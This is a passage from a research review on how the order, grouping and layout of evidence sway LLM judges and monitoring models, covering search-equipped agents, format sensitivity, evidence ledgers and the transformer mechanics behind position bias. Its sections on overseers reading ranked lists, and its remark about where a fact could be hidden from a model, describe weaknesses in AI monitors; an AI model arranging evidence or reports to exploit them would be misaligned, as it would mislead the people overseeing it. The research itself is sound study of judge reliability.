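The researchers made the Ibis0 models by training Qwen3 to state accurate probabilities. The classifier version had the best overall accuracy score of all the models but also the largest position effect, so a model can forecast well and still change its forecast when the evidence is reordered.

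When Qwen3 and Ibis0 wrote out their reasoning before answering, their results shifted by about half a deciban towards the later positions (−0.49 and −0.45, respectively), although the interval for Qwen3 only just excludes zero. Ibis0 moved past neutral to a slight preference for later evidence. The effect for GPT-5.6-sol is too small to distinguish from zero.

Shifts this small would change a verdict only when the judge was already close to its threshold. But the probe didn't include conflicting items, which produce the largest order effects in people, so contrast between opposing evidence can't explain the shifts. In the belief-adjustment model, a neutral item has a strength of zero and doesn't change belief, so the position of a single supporting item among neutral ones makes no difference. The researchers also showed the models a supporting result together with a refuting one of equal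 size, but they averaged over the two orders because they were studying a different question.

The figures are also averages with a sign, so opposite effects on different hypotheses can cancel, as they can in net position bias.

### An early result from civil cases

The first version of *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) was posted when models were much weaker, but it is still one of the few tests on evidence from real disputes. The researchers collected 657 Chinese civil judgments on matters such as leases, inheritance and unpaid wages. Six models read each side's list of evidence, worked out the likely facts, and predicted whether the court would grant the plaintiff's claims. Where both sides had submitted evidence, the models did this twice, once with the plaintiff's evidence last and once with the defendant's last.

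Liu, Tong and colleagues conclude that the models favoured the party whose evidence came last, as the mock jurors in the case of Hans did. When the plaintiff's evidence came last, the models predicted, on average, that the plaintiff would lose completely in 6.0% of cases and win completely in 19.2%. When the defendant's evidence came last, those figures were 8.8% and 17.5%.

The pattern is weaker than these averages suggest. Nearly all of the change in the loss rate comes from Claude 3.5, which predicted a loss in 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 18.4% when the defendant's did. Without Claude 3.5, the average change is about 0.1 percentage points, and GPT-4o moved slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence is somewhat broader for complete wins, which four of the six models predicted more often when the plaintiff's evidence came last.

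The order also affected accuracy. Claude 3.5 judged 40% of the claims correctly when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 50% when the defendant's did, and GPT-4o improved from 42% to 49%. Plaintiffs in these cases actually lost completely 17% of the time, so Claude 3.5 was far too generous to them when their evidence came last and about right when the defendant's did. A preference for the last speaker can cancel another bias by chance, so this improvement is not a good reason to rely on it.

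### When the judge has to find the evidence

In all the experiments so far, the judge received a complete file. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared this with a judge that has to search for documents and decide which to open. Their results are the best evidence that order matters little to a capable model with the complete file, but they also suggest that it can matter a great deal when the model has to find the documents itself.

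Xiao and Yu wrote a program that generated 200 small fictional worlds, so that no model could know the answers in advance. In one world the question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents correctly named Ines Ashdown, two named Maren Morrow, and 15 were about something else. Each document was about 17 words long.

In the search condition, the model had two tools. One searched the collection and returned three results, each with a title and a nine-word excerpt. The other opened a document in full. The model could make three calls, enough to search once and open two documents. The first page of results always contained one document for the right answer, one for the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The two versions differed only in whether the document for the wrong answer came above or below the one for the right answer.

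In the full-reading condition, the model had no tools and received all five relevant documents in its prompt, with either a wrong or a right one first. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first:

| Model | Searching | Reading everything | Chose neither answer when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
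| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

When everything was in the prompt, nine of the ten models (all but Qwen3-Next) showed no detectable effect, and the data rule out effects larger than 5 points for them. When the models had to search, nine showed clear effects of 7.6 to 66 points. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is unreliable because about a fifth of its replies were empty. Depending on what those replies would have been, its effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points. GLM-5's effect looks small mainly because it declined to choose in 89% of the trials, and only the remaining trials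 could show a wrong answer.

The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, which depends a lot on the details of the search tool. Two earlier versions of the tool, with looser limits and a different way of building the first page, also gave positive estimates for all ten models. But the estimate for Claude Opus 5 was 7 points in one and 36 in the other, compared with 26 in the final version.

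### Why the two conditions are not a matched pair

Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions differ in several ways, so the results don't establish that searching itself multiplies the effect of order. The full-reading condition gives the model the full text, while the search condition gives it excerpts until it uses a call to open a document. In the full-reading condition, the researchers also shuffled the other four documents separately for each version, so more than the first position changed. Those runs came from an earlier stage of the project.

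The most important difference may be the balance of evidence each model sees. A model that reads everything sees three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, which gives it a reason to choose the right one. A model that searches sees one of each on the first page and has few calls left to find the others. Swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict mostly when they are close, and the evidence on that first page is evenly split. A fairer comparison would give the full-reading model only the two documents from the first page.

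The measure could also miss an effect because it counts only wrong answers. Models that read everything almost never gave one, though some often refused to choose. GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 125 of 200 worlds when a wrong document came first and in 141 when a right one did. Most of the difference comes from refusals, which the table doesn't count. GLM-5 went from 60 correct answers to 73 in the same comparison. Either difference could be chance, but "no detectable effect" here means only that order didn't make the models adopt the wrong answer, and it may still have affected whether they answered at all.

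These limits help to explain why Bounite and Iklassov found so much more order dependence in judges that also had the whole file. Xiao and Yu's files contain five documents of 17 words each, about 90 words in all, and pose a simple factual question. A gate file contains a policy and a conversation, and the judge has to apply one to the other. Bounite and Iklassov also tried up to eleven orders of each case and counted any change of verdict, whereas Xiao and Yu compared the average rate of wrong answers between two versions. The judges that changed most often in the gate experiment were small open models, while most of Xiao and Yu's ten judges are larger commercial ones. The two studies are compatible if order barely affects a strong model reading a short, lopsided file but does affect a weak model reading a long, balanced one. There is little evidence about cases between those extremes.

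### An overseer who reads from a list

Human overseers and monitoring models usually start from a list, such as search results, flagged log entries or the files an agent has changed, and open some of the items. They rarely get a complete file of 90 words, so the search condition resembles their work more closely than the full-reading condition does. If the search results generalize, a judge that looks stable when testers give it the whole file may still depend on order when it has to choose what to read. To detect this, testers would need to give it the same tools and limits that it will have in use.

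The order of a list can affect a verdict by influencing what the judge opens, or by influencing what it makes of documents that it has opened. Xiao and Yu recorded which documents each model opened, and both seem to happen. These are the results when the wrong document came first:

| Model | Opened the right document | Wrong answers after opening it | Wrong answers without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
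| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 200 trials | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175 of 199 | 12% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 of 200 | 66% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 of 200 | 69% | 29% |

Claude Opus 5 usually stopped before opening the right document, but never gave the wrong answer after opening it. For an overseer like this, the problem is failing to read the relevant evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, so getting them to read more would probably not have helped much. GPT-5.6 Sol's 29% comes from only seven trials.

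The models chose what to open, so the trials in which Claude Opus 5 read further may differ in other ways from those in which it stopped. The excerpts also often revealed the first name in the answer, so a model that opened nothing had still seen part of the evidence. A check of the grading found some answers that merely mentioned the wrong name. Correcting those lowers Claude Opus 5's 43% to 37%, but the pattern remains.

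Search engines put relevant documents near the top, so some trust in the first result is reasonable, and a reader with little time should usually start there. But a high rank is weak evidence that a document is true, and in this experiment the researchers had fixed the ranking without regard to truth. Treating rank as a sign of reliability would often work well for a model or a human overseer in other settings. The experiment had no human participants, though, so it didn't measure how strongly people would react.

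Suggesting an answer before the model searches can matter even more than the order of the list. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the model to check it. This adds a claim as well as changing the arrangement, but many reports that agents write about their own work also start with the conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of trials in which any search found a document against the suggestion fell from 76% to 20.5%, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Opus 5 and both Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable loss.

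GPT-5.6 Luna's searches explain much of its loss. The share of searches containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and a keyword search for a name mostly returns documents that mention it. The model may have been looking for confirmation, or it may just have searched for the name it was asked to check. The experiment can't show which, but the reason made no difference to the verdict because the model never saw the opposing documents.

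## Grouping, layout and narrative form

Even when the order of the evidence is fixed, the person organizing it can still choose whether to present it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, which facts to group together, and whether to tell them as a story. Language models' reputation for being very sensitive to such choices comes mostly from tests in which they answered questions rather than judged a case.

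### How much of the sensitivity came from the scoring

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions, and how well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another.

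Some of these swings may come from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six collections, using 12 templates with different instructions and option labels. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it writes. With that method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote its answer and an LLM judge compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

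The template can still affect individual results. When people checked samples of the written answers, 73% of the questions got the same result (right or wrong) under all 12 templates, while at least one template changed the result on the other 27%. Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change in both directions, just as net position bias can be zero while the flip rate is high. Hua and colleagues also relied on an LLM judge for their measurements, which leaves open how stable the judge's own verdicts are.

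### What layout does to LLM judges

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured that stability for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw every item twice under each of two wordings of the instruction, so that the researchers could subtract the variation between repeats of the same wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, but the drop exceeded the researchers' threshold for practical importance on only two. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Because the items stayed the same, the study measured sensitivity to instructions, not to the layout of evidence.

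The researchers withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because it put the correct answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have got a perfect score.

The effect of prompt format on judges varies. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a study of judges that score how AI agents use software tools, reports a gap of more than 5 points between prompt formats for one combination of judge and agent. Changing the randomness of a judge's answers moved its scores by at most 0.6 points. For a second combination, the format effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

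The answer format can also affect the verdict. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests on models from around 2025 in which the same text averaged 1.68 for sexism when the judge scored it from 1 to 5, but 3.17 when the judge chose a letter from A to E. One model also gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored several criteria together.

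*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that a model forms much the same internal judgment whichever answer format is requested, but that the format determines whether this judgment reaches the output. To test this, the researchers copied the internal signal from a star-rating prompt into a classification prompt. On one dataset of sentence pairs, this flipped 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts but about 4% or fewer in each of four other models, so the explanation may not apply widely.

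*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026) contains the most direct test of layout, comparing the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. (The position-bias study by Shi and colleagues has a similar title but is a separate paper.) Two people each compared 30 such pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices were close to chance. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown almost every time. The sample is small, but the gap between people and judges is very large. An organizer who puts one side's evidence in bullets and the other side's in a paragraph might therefore gain an advantage, although this experiment compared finished answers and not case files.

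*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding text around the evidence affects judges that label replies as safe or unsafe. Most judges barely moved, but a few changed their verdicts much more often than they did when given the same input again. In the two most affected judges, text that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts, and text that added a claim flipped 5% to 6%.

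### Prose, a ledger and a rule

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) provides the best test of how grouping affects a judge that has to weigh conflicting reports. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios and gave them to 13 models. In one scenario, the model must decide whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00, and later reports from two sources disagree. The scenario also lists how often each source was right in eight earlier cases.

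The researchers measured how much the models' choices depended on different features of the file. To test the effect of text order, they swapped the two conflicting reports without changing the stated times. To test the use of track records, they gave one source a record of seven correct reports out of eight and the other four out of eight, then exchanged the records. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the choice in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. For text order, a positive number means the choice moved toward the report shown first, and a negative number means it moved toward the one shown second.

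| Model | Named the more reliable source | Effect of exchanging track records | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 4.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | +1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | +5.7 |
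| InternVL3.5-8B | 49% | 4.7 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 0.3 | +20.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 76% | 0.4 | +39.4 |

(Two smaller Qwen models gave a usable answer less than half of the time.)

Order effects ranged from strong recency to strong primacy, and some models had almost none. GPT-5.4's effect averaged 13.8 points, but it was 1.7 points under one version of the timeline and 26.0 under another.

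Nearly all the larger models could identify the source with the better record, but several did not use it in their decisions, which is hard to justify. Suppose one source is right 7/8 of the time and the other half of the time. When their reports conflict, the odds favour the better source by (7/8 × 1/2) / (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. Swapping the records reverses these odds, so the choice should usually change too, unless something else in the file outweighs them.

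The four models that gave the track records substantial weight had order effects below 6 points, while the other seven had effects of 8 points or more. This fits the earlier finding that position matters mostly in close calls, because two reports look equally good to a judge that ignores what distinguishes them. But the models differ in many other ways, and 11 models are too few to rule those out as the cause.

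Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a different presentation would help. In all 500 scenarios, they gave three Qwen models extra text just before the question. The text was either irrelevant filler, a prose restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts in a ledger grouped by source, or the ledger followed by a rule for weighing evidence. The rule was to consider each source's reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and not to decide on text order alone.

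| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-27B: track records | Qwen3.5-27B: text order | Qwen3.6-27B: track records | Qwen3.6-27B: text order | Qwen3.5-9B: track records | Qwen3.5-9B: text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −41.8 | 4.6 | −26.7 | 0.4 | +16.7 |
| Irrelevant filler | 0.2 | −16.0 | 0.8 | −11.7 | 0.6 | +34.9 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | −6.6 | 13.6 | −3.3 | 0.2 | +26.4 |
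| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | −2.1 | 17.8 | −2.2 | 0.2 | +26.5 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | −1.7 | 65.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 | +26.1 |

Grouping the facts had very little effect on how much the models used track records. Compared with prose, the ledger changed the effect of track records by −0.4 points in Qwen3.5-27B and +4.2 in Qwen3.6-27B, and neither change passed the researchers' corrected significance test. The rule added 39.2 and 47.2 points, respectively. Repeating the facts in prose also helped both models, so a reader who compared only the first and last rows could wrongly attribute the gains from repetition and the rule to the ledger.

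The ledger did help the judges notice when two reports came from the same original evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, replacing a shared origin with separate ones moved the choice by 59.4 points with no added text, 44.8 with prose and 54.2 with the ledger. In the other two models, the effect also shrank with prose and recovered with the ledger. Prose seems to have obscured where the reports came from, and grouping by source largely corrected this.

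Most of the fall in order effects didn't depend on the facts or the ledger. Irrelevant filler cut the order effect by more than half in both 27B models but doubled it in Qwen3.5-9B. Both results could arise because filler moves the last report further from the question, which would weaken recency in the larger models and strengthen primacy in the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that order shouldn't decide the matter left its order effect at 26 points.

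These changes are too large to be due to chance, because resubmitting the original files changed at most 1.4% of decisions. But the researchers tested the rule only together with the ledger, so it might work just as well with prose or with no restatement. The rule made two models use track records more, but most of the disputes had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that it made their verdicts more accurate. When a trusted record settled the dispute, all three models were right every time under every presentation.

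### Evidence graphs and records

A ledger only groups facts, while an *evidence graph* also links each claim to the passages that bear on it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, tested one on LLM judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. The judges looked for errors in answers that other models had written from source documents, and human annotators had already marked the real errors.

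With the full source in ordinary text, the judge found 92.7% of the errors and raised 3.36 false alarms per error-free answer. When the researchers gave it the graph as text, it found 97.9% but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms, or about 18 per error-free answer, which would overwhelm a human overseer.

The graph was still useful. A program that applied fixed rules to it, without any text from a language model, found about as many errors as the LLM judge in a larger comparison (92.7% against 91.5%) and raised fewer false alarms (5.6 against 7.5). The LLM judge apparently couldn't use the graph in the same way. A small model had built the graph by deciding which claims follow from which passages, so the graph adds new judgments to the source rather than just rearranging it. In that respect it is more like the heading "Damage in transit" in Vera's file than a heading that repeats the driver's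 name.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint was simpler and worked better. False alarms dropped from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while errors found fell by only half a point. This test changed the layout and the instructions at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the numbers alone contributed. When Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to restate the source before judging, its accuracy on a set of summaries fell from 70.0% to 66.5%. A restatement did help in the experiment with track records, perhaps because the researchers wrote it themselves.

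Structured records can also distract a judge from the evidence beside them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that check whether technical standards are still current. Gemini caught 22 of 24 outdated documents from the texts alone. When the researchers added a status record that lacked the relevant replacements, Gemini caught only 4, and GPT-5.5's count fell from 24 to 10. Changing the entry from "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" didn't restore any judge's earlier performance. This effect comes from the record's content rather than its layout, but anyone who builds a record has to decide what to include, and a judge may take an item's absence as evidence that it doesn't exist.

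Grouping a case with earlier ones changes the content as well as the arrangement. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three similar past cases beside each of 65 borderline requests, such as a refund claim just outside the limits. Switching the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 points. When no decisions were recorded, the model approved requests 26.2 points less often if the facts of the past cases supported approval than if they supported denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison.

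### Listing both sides, then ruling one way

Sorting evidence into points for and against a claim is a common way to encourage a balanced verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested this approach on 150 real-world claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail, with three examples, and told judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side. The four judges still answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 21% to 48% of cases.

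Xu then had each judge list the supporting and refuting evidence first and give its verdict with that list in view.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts without a list | One-sided verdicts with a list | Of those, cases where the judge had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
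| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

Three judges gave fewer one-sided verdicts, but this was partly because they called more claims conflicting overall. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, but it also wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. In most cases where GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still gave a one-sided verdict, they had first written down evidence for the other side, typically two items. An overseer who sees a balanced list of evidence above a verdict therefore can't assume that the list influenced it.

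The instructions again had a larger effect than the grouping. When Xu cut the instructions to the four label names, each with a short explanation, the share of one-sided verdicts rose by 15 to 38 points, depending on the judge, to between 59% and 64%. Listing the evidence had lowered that share by 8 to 11 points in the three judges that improved.

Ruling one way after listing both sides isn't always a mistake. Jurors have to do it in every contested trial, and two weak objections shouldn't cancel strong evidence. Xu counts these verdicts as errors because the dataset labels the claims "conflicting", but that label is uncertain. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. The experiment is good evidence that judges can write down counterevidence and then rule against it, but it doesn't reliably measure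 how often they are wrong to do so.

### Nobody has yet matched the story-order experiment

Switching between story order and witness order changed mock jurors' conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points. None of the language model experiments described so far gives a judge the same testimony in both orders, so it is an open question whether LLM judges favour the side whose evidence forms a story.

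The ledger that Zhang and colleagues tested resembles witness order, because it groups facts by source. But their prose version wasn't a story with motives and consequences, and each scenario has a single disputed fact, such as where a binder is. They wrote 80 of the 500 scenarios in more natural language, and the largest order effects were smaller in those. Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 43.7 points to 31.9, and Qwen3.6-27B's from 28.1 to 13.8. But these were different scenarios, so the writing style may not be the cause.

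*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of form. The researchers gave language models the same propositions, either as connected prose or as explicit instructions, and asked the models to write programs from them. They had predicted that programs written from explicit instructions would behave more alike than those written from prose, but the results didn't support this. Writing a program from a theory is very different from reaching a verdict on conflicting testimony, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of stories in court.

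Simulated jurors would suit an experiment on story order. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, and they made 432,000 decisions. Each case had 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from conservative to liberal, and two defendants with different backgrounds. The jurors decided with and without an emotional statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant.

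The severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. The statement made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models, though no model's average changed by more than 0.6 points on a 15-point scale. Jurors tended to be more lenient towards defendants from a background similar to their own. But a statement adds claims and emotion to the case, and Wu didn't vary the order of the evidence.

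A proper test could reuse the design of the Johnson experiment, with a time and a source in every sentence. Testers could give an LLM judge all four versions of each case and measure how often its verdict flips between versions, as well as the conviction rate for each version. They could use many cases, with several witness orders for each.

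## Why position matters inside a language model

A shuffled case file contains the same words as the original, so a changed verdict must come from how the model processes the words' positions. Nearly all current language models use a design called the *transformer*. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of order to two parts of this design, the causal mask and position encoding.

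### How a transformer reads a file

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* updates every token's numbers with information from other tokens. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is, leaving out a scaling constant,

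A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ), summed over m = 1, …, i

The model computes a "query" *q* and a "key" *k* from each token's numbers, and their product is large when the two match. The sum stops at *i* because the *causal mask* lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, so the mask keeps that token hidden.

The formula doesn't include the distance between tokens, so models add a *position encoding*. The most popular kind, rotary encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them and tends to weaken as that distance grows. The other parts of a transformer process each token separately, so order can affect the result only through the mask and the encoding.

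Suppose a judge reads three documents from Vera's dispute, one about the bang in the van, one about the signature and one about the children, and then gives a verdict.

| Document | Can draw on, in the order bang, signature, children | Can draw on, in the order children, signature, bang |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | neither of the others | children and signature |
| Signature | bang | children |
| Children | bang and signature | neither of the others |

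In both orders, the verdict comes after all three documents, so the model can use all of them to produce it. But the numbers that represent the signature already include information about the bang in the first order and about the children in the second. If each document has 100 tokens, the report of the bang also starts 300 tokens before the verdict in the first order but only 100 tokens before it in the second.

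### Why the ends have an advantage

The first document can affect the verdict directly and also through the documents after it, while the last has only the direct route. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates the effect for an untrained model, in which each token gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. If each document is a single token and the verdict depends on the numbers for the third, the formulas give these shares of influence:

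| Model | First document | Second document | Third document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers of attention | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the token's old numbers | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row includes a *residual connection*, which carries a token's existing numbers forward alongside each update. With it, both ends have more influence than the middle.

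Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that without residual connections, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't behave like this. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of the residual connections in ten trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Including these connections in the prediction cut the average gap between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1.

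Chowdhury found the U-shape in an untrained 24-layer model, with or without rotary encoding. Training the same model widened the gap between the most and least influential positions from a factor of 100 to about 1,000. In the trained version, the advantage at the end also extended over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens. This matters for a case file because the very last tokens usually belong to the question, not the evidence.

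Influence here means how much a small change to a token would change the output, not how often the model answers correctly. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that neither the mask nor the residual connections force a U-shape in every model. The architecture is better understood as a starting bias that training can strengthen or weaken.

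### The U-shaped curve, then and now

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that models' accuracy followed a U-shape as the passage containing the answer moved from first to last. The models received questions from Google searches along with 20 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8% of the time when that passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages it scored 56.1%, slightly better than with the answer in the middle. Claude-1.3 varied much less, between 55.9% and 60.1%.

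*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) concludes that newer models have largely overcome the tendency to miss information in the middle of long inputs, although accuracy on one task still fell to 50–53% when the input exceeded about 70,000 tokens. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the input. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still much less accurate in the middle than at either end, and its accuracy at drawing inferences dropped to nearly 50% there.

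The effect of position also depends on the kind of question. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no drop in performance for facts in the middle of the text, even when the text filled 97.5% of Claude's *context window*, the most text a model can take in at once. Each query named a specific drug, target and test, which makes the right entry much easier to find than a passage that is only relevant to the question.

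The worst position for a fact depends on how much of the model's context window the text fills. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the U-shape appeared when the text filled up to about half of the window. In longer texts, only the end kept its advantage over the middle. Someone who wanted to hide a fact from a model would therefore need to know both how long the file was and which model would read it.

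### What training contributes

In another paper with the main title *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on memory tasks that used lists of 64 nouns.

| Training task | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | All the words, in any order | Near-perfect recall, usually starting with the beginning of the list |
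| Running span | The last one to seven words | Better recall of words nearer the end |
| Both | Both | U-shaped accuracy in GPT-2; near-perfect recall in Llama, which started from either end |

The recency effect is easy to explain because the running span task requires later words more often. The primacy effect is more surprising, because free recall requires every word equally and the researchers shuffled the target answers, so the data didn't favor starting with the first word.

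Salvatore and colleagues then trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, showed strong primacy. T5 has a *bidirectional* encoder, meaning each word can draw on the words on both sides of it. It showed no primacy and was about equally likely to start its recall anywhere in the list.

The recurrent network has no causal mask, but like GPT-2 it processes each item without access to later ones. One-way reading is therefore a more likely cause of the primacy than anything specific to attention. The comparison isn't conclusive, because T5 differs from the other models in several ways. But Liu and colleagues found something similar in Flan-UL2, another model with a bidirectional encoder. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 percentage points across positions in texts no longer than those it had trained on. In longer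 texts, its accuracy was lower for positions in the middle.

Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the layers that show an *attention sink*, a pattern in which a large share of attention goes to the first token regardless of its content. This removed the primacy and reduced free recall, but had no significant effect on the running span task. The intervention was crude because it disrupted whole layers.

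Training can also reduce the bias. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text largely removed its weakness in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar improvement in Hunyuan-A13B as training on long texts continued. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data favoured both ends.

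A judge's preference can reverse between tasks, as GPT-5.4-mini's did between school texts and student essays. The reversal probably comes from what the model learned in training about each kind of text or instruction. The architecture can't easily explain it, because the mask and the position encoding are the same for both tasks.

### Removing order from the computation

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the two parts they had identified. Their method, PINE, changes how a trained model computes attention between documents without altering its parameters.

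PINE first lets every document attend to all the others, while the words within each document keep their usual order. It then replaces the documents' original positions by measuring how much attention each document would give to each of the others without position encoding, and placing those that would get the most attention closest to it. If the bang is more relevant to the signature than the children are, the model processes the signature as if the order were children, bang, signature, regardless of the order in the file. PINE ranks the documents separately, in the same way, for the tokens that follow them and produce the verdict.

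Neither step uses the original order of the documents. If a layer's input doesn't depend on that order, its output doesn't either. The first layer starts from the words alone, so every later layer and the verdict are also independent of the order. Changing only these two parts removes the order effect completely, which is strong evidence that they cause it. This doesn't explain why a particular model favours the first position or the last.

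Wang and colleagues also tested whether PINE makes judges more accurate. These are the percentages of correct choices between two answers to reasoning problems:

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
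| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
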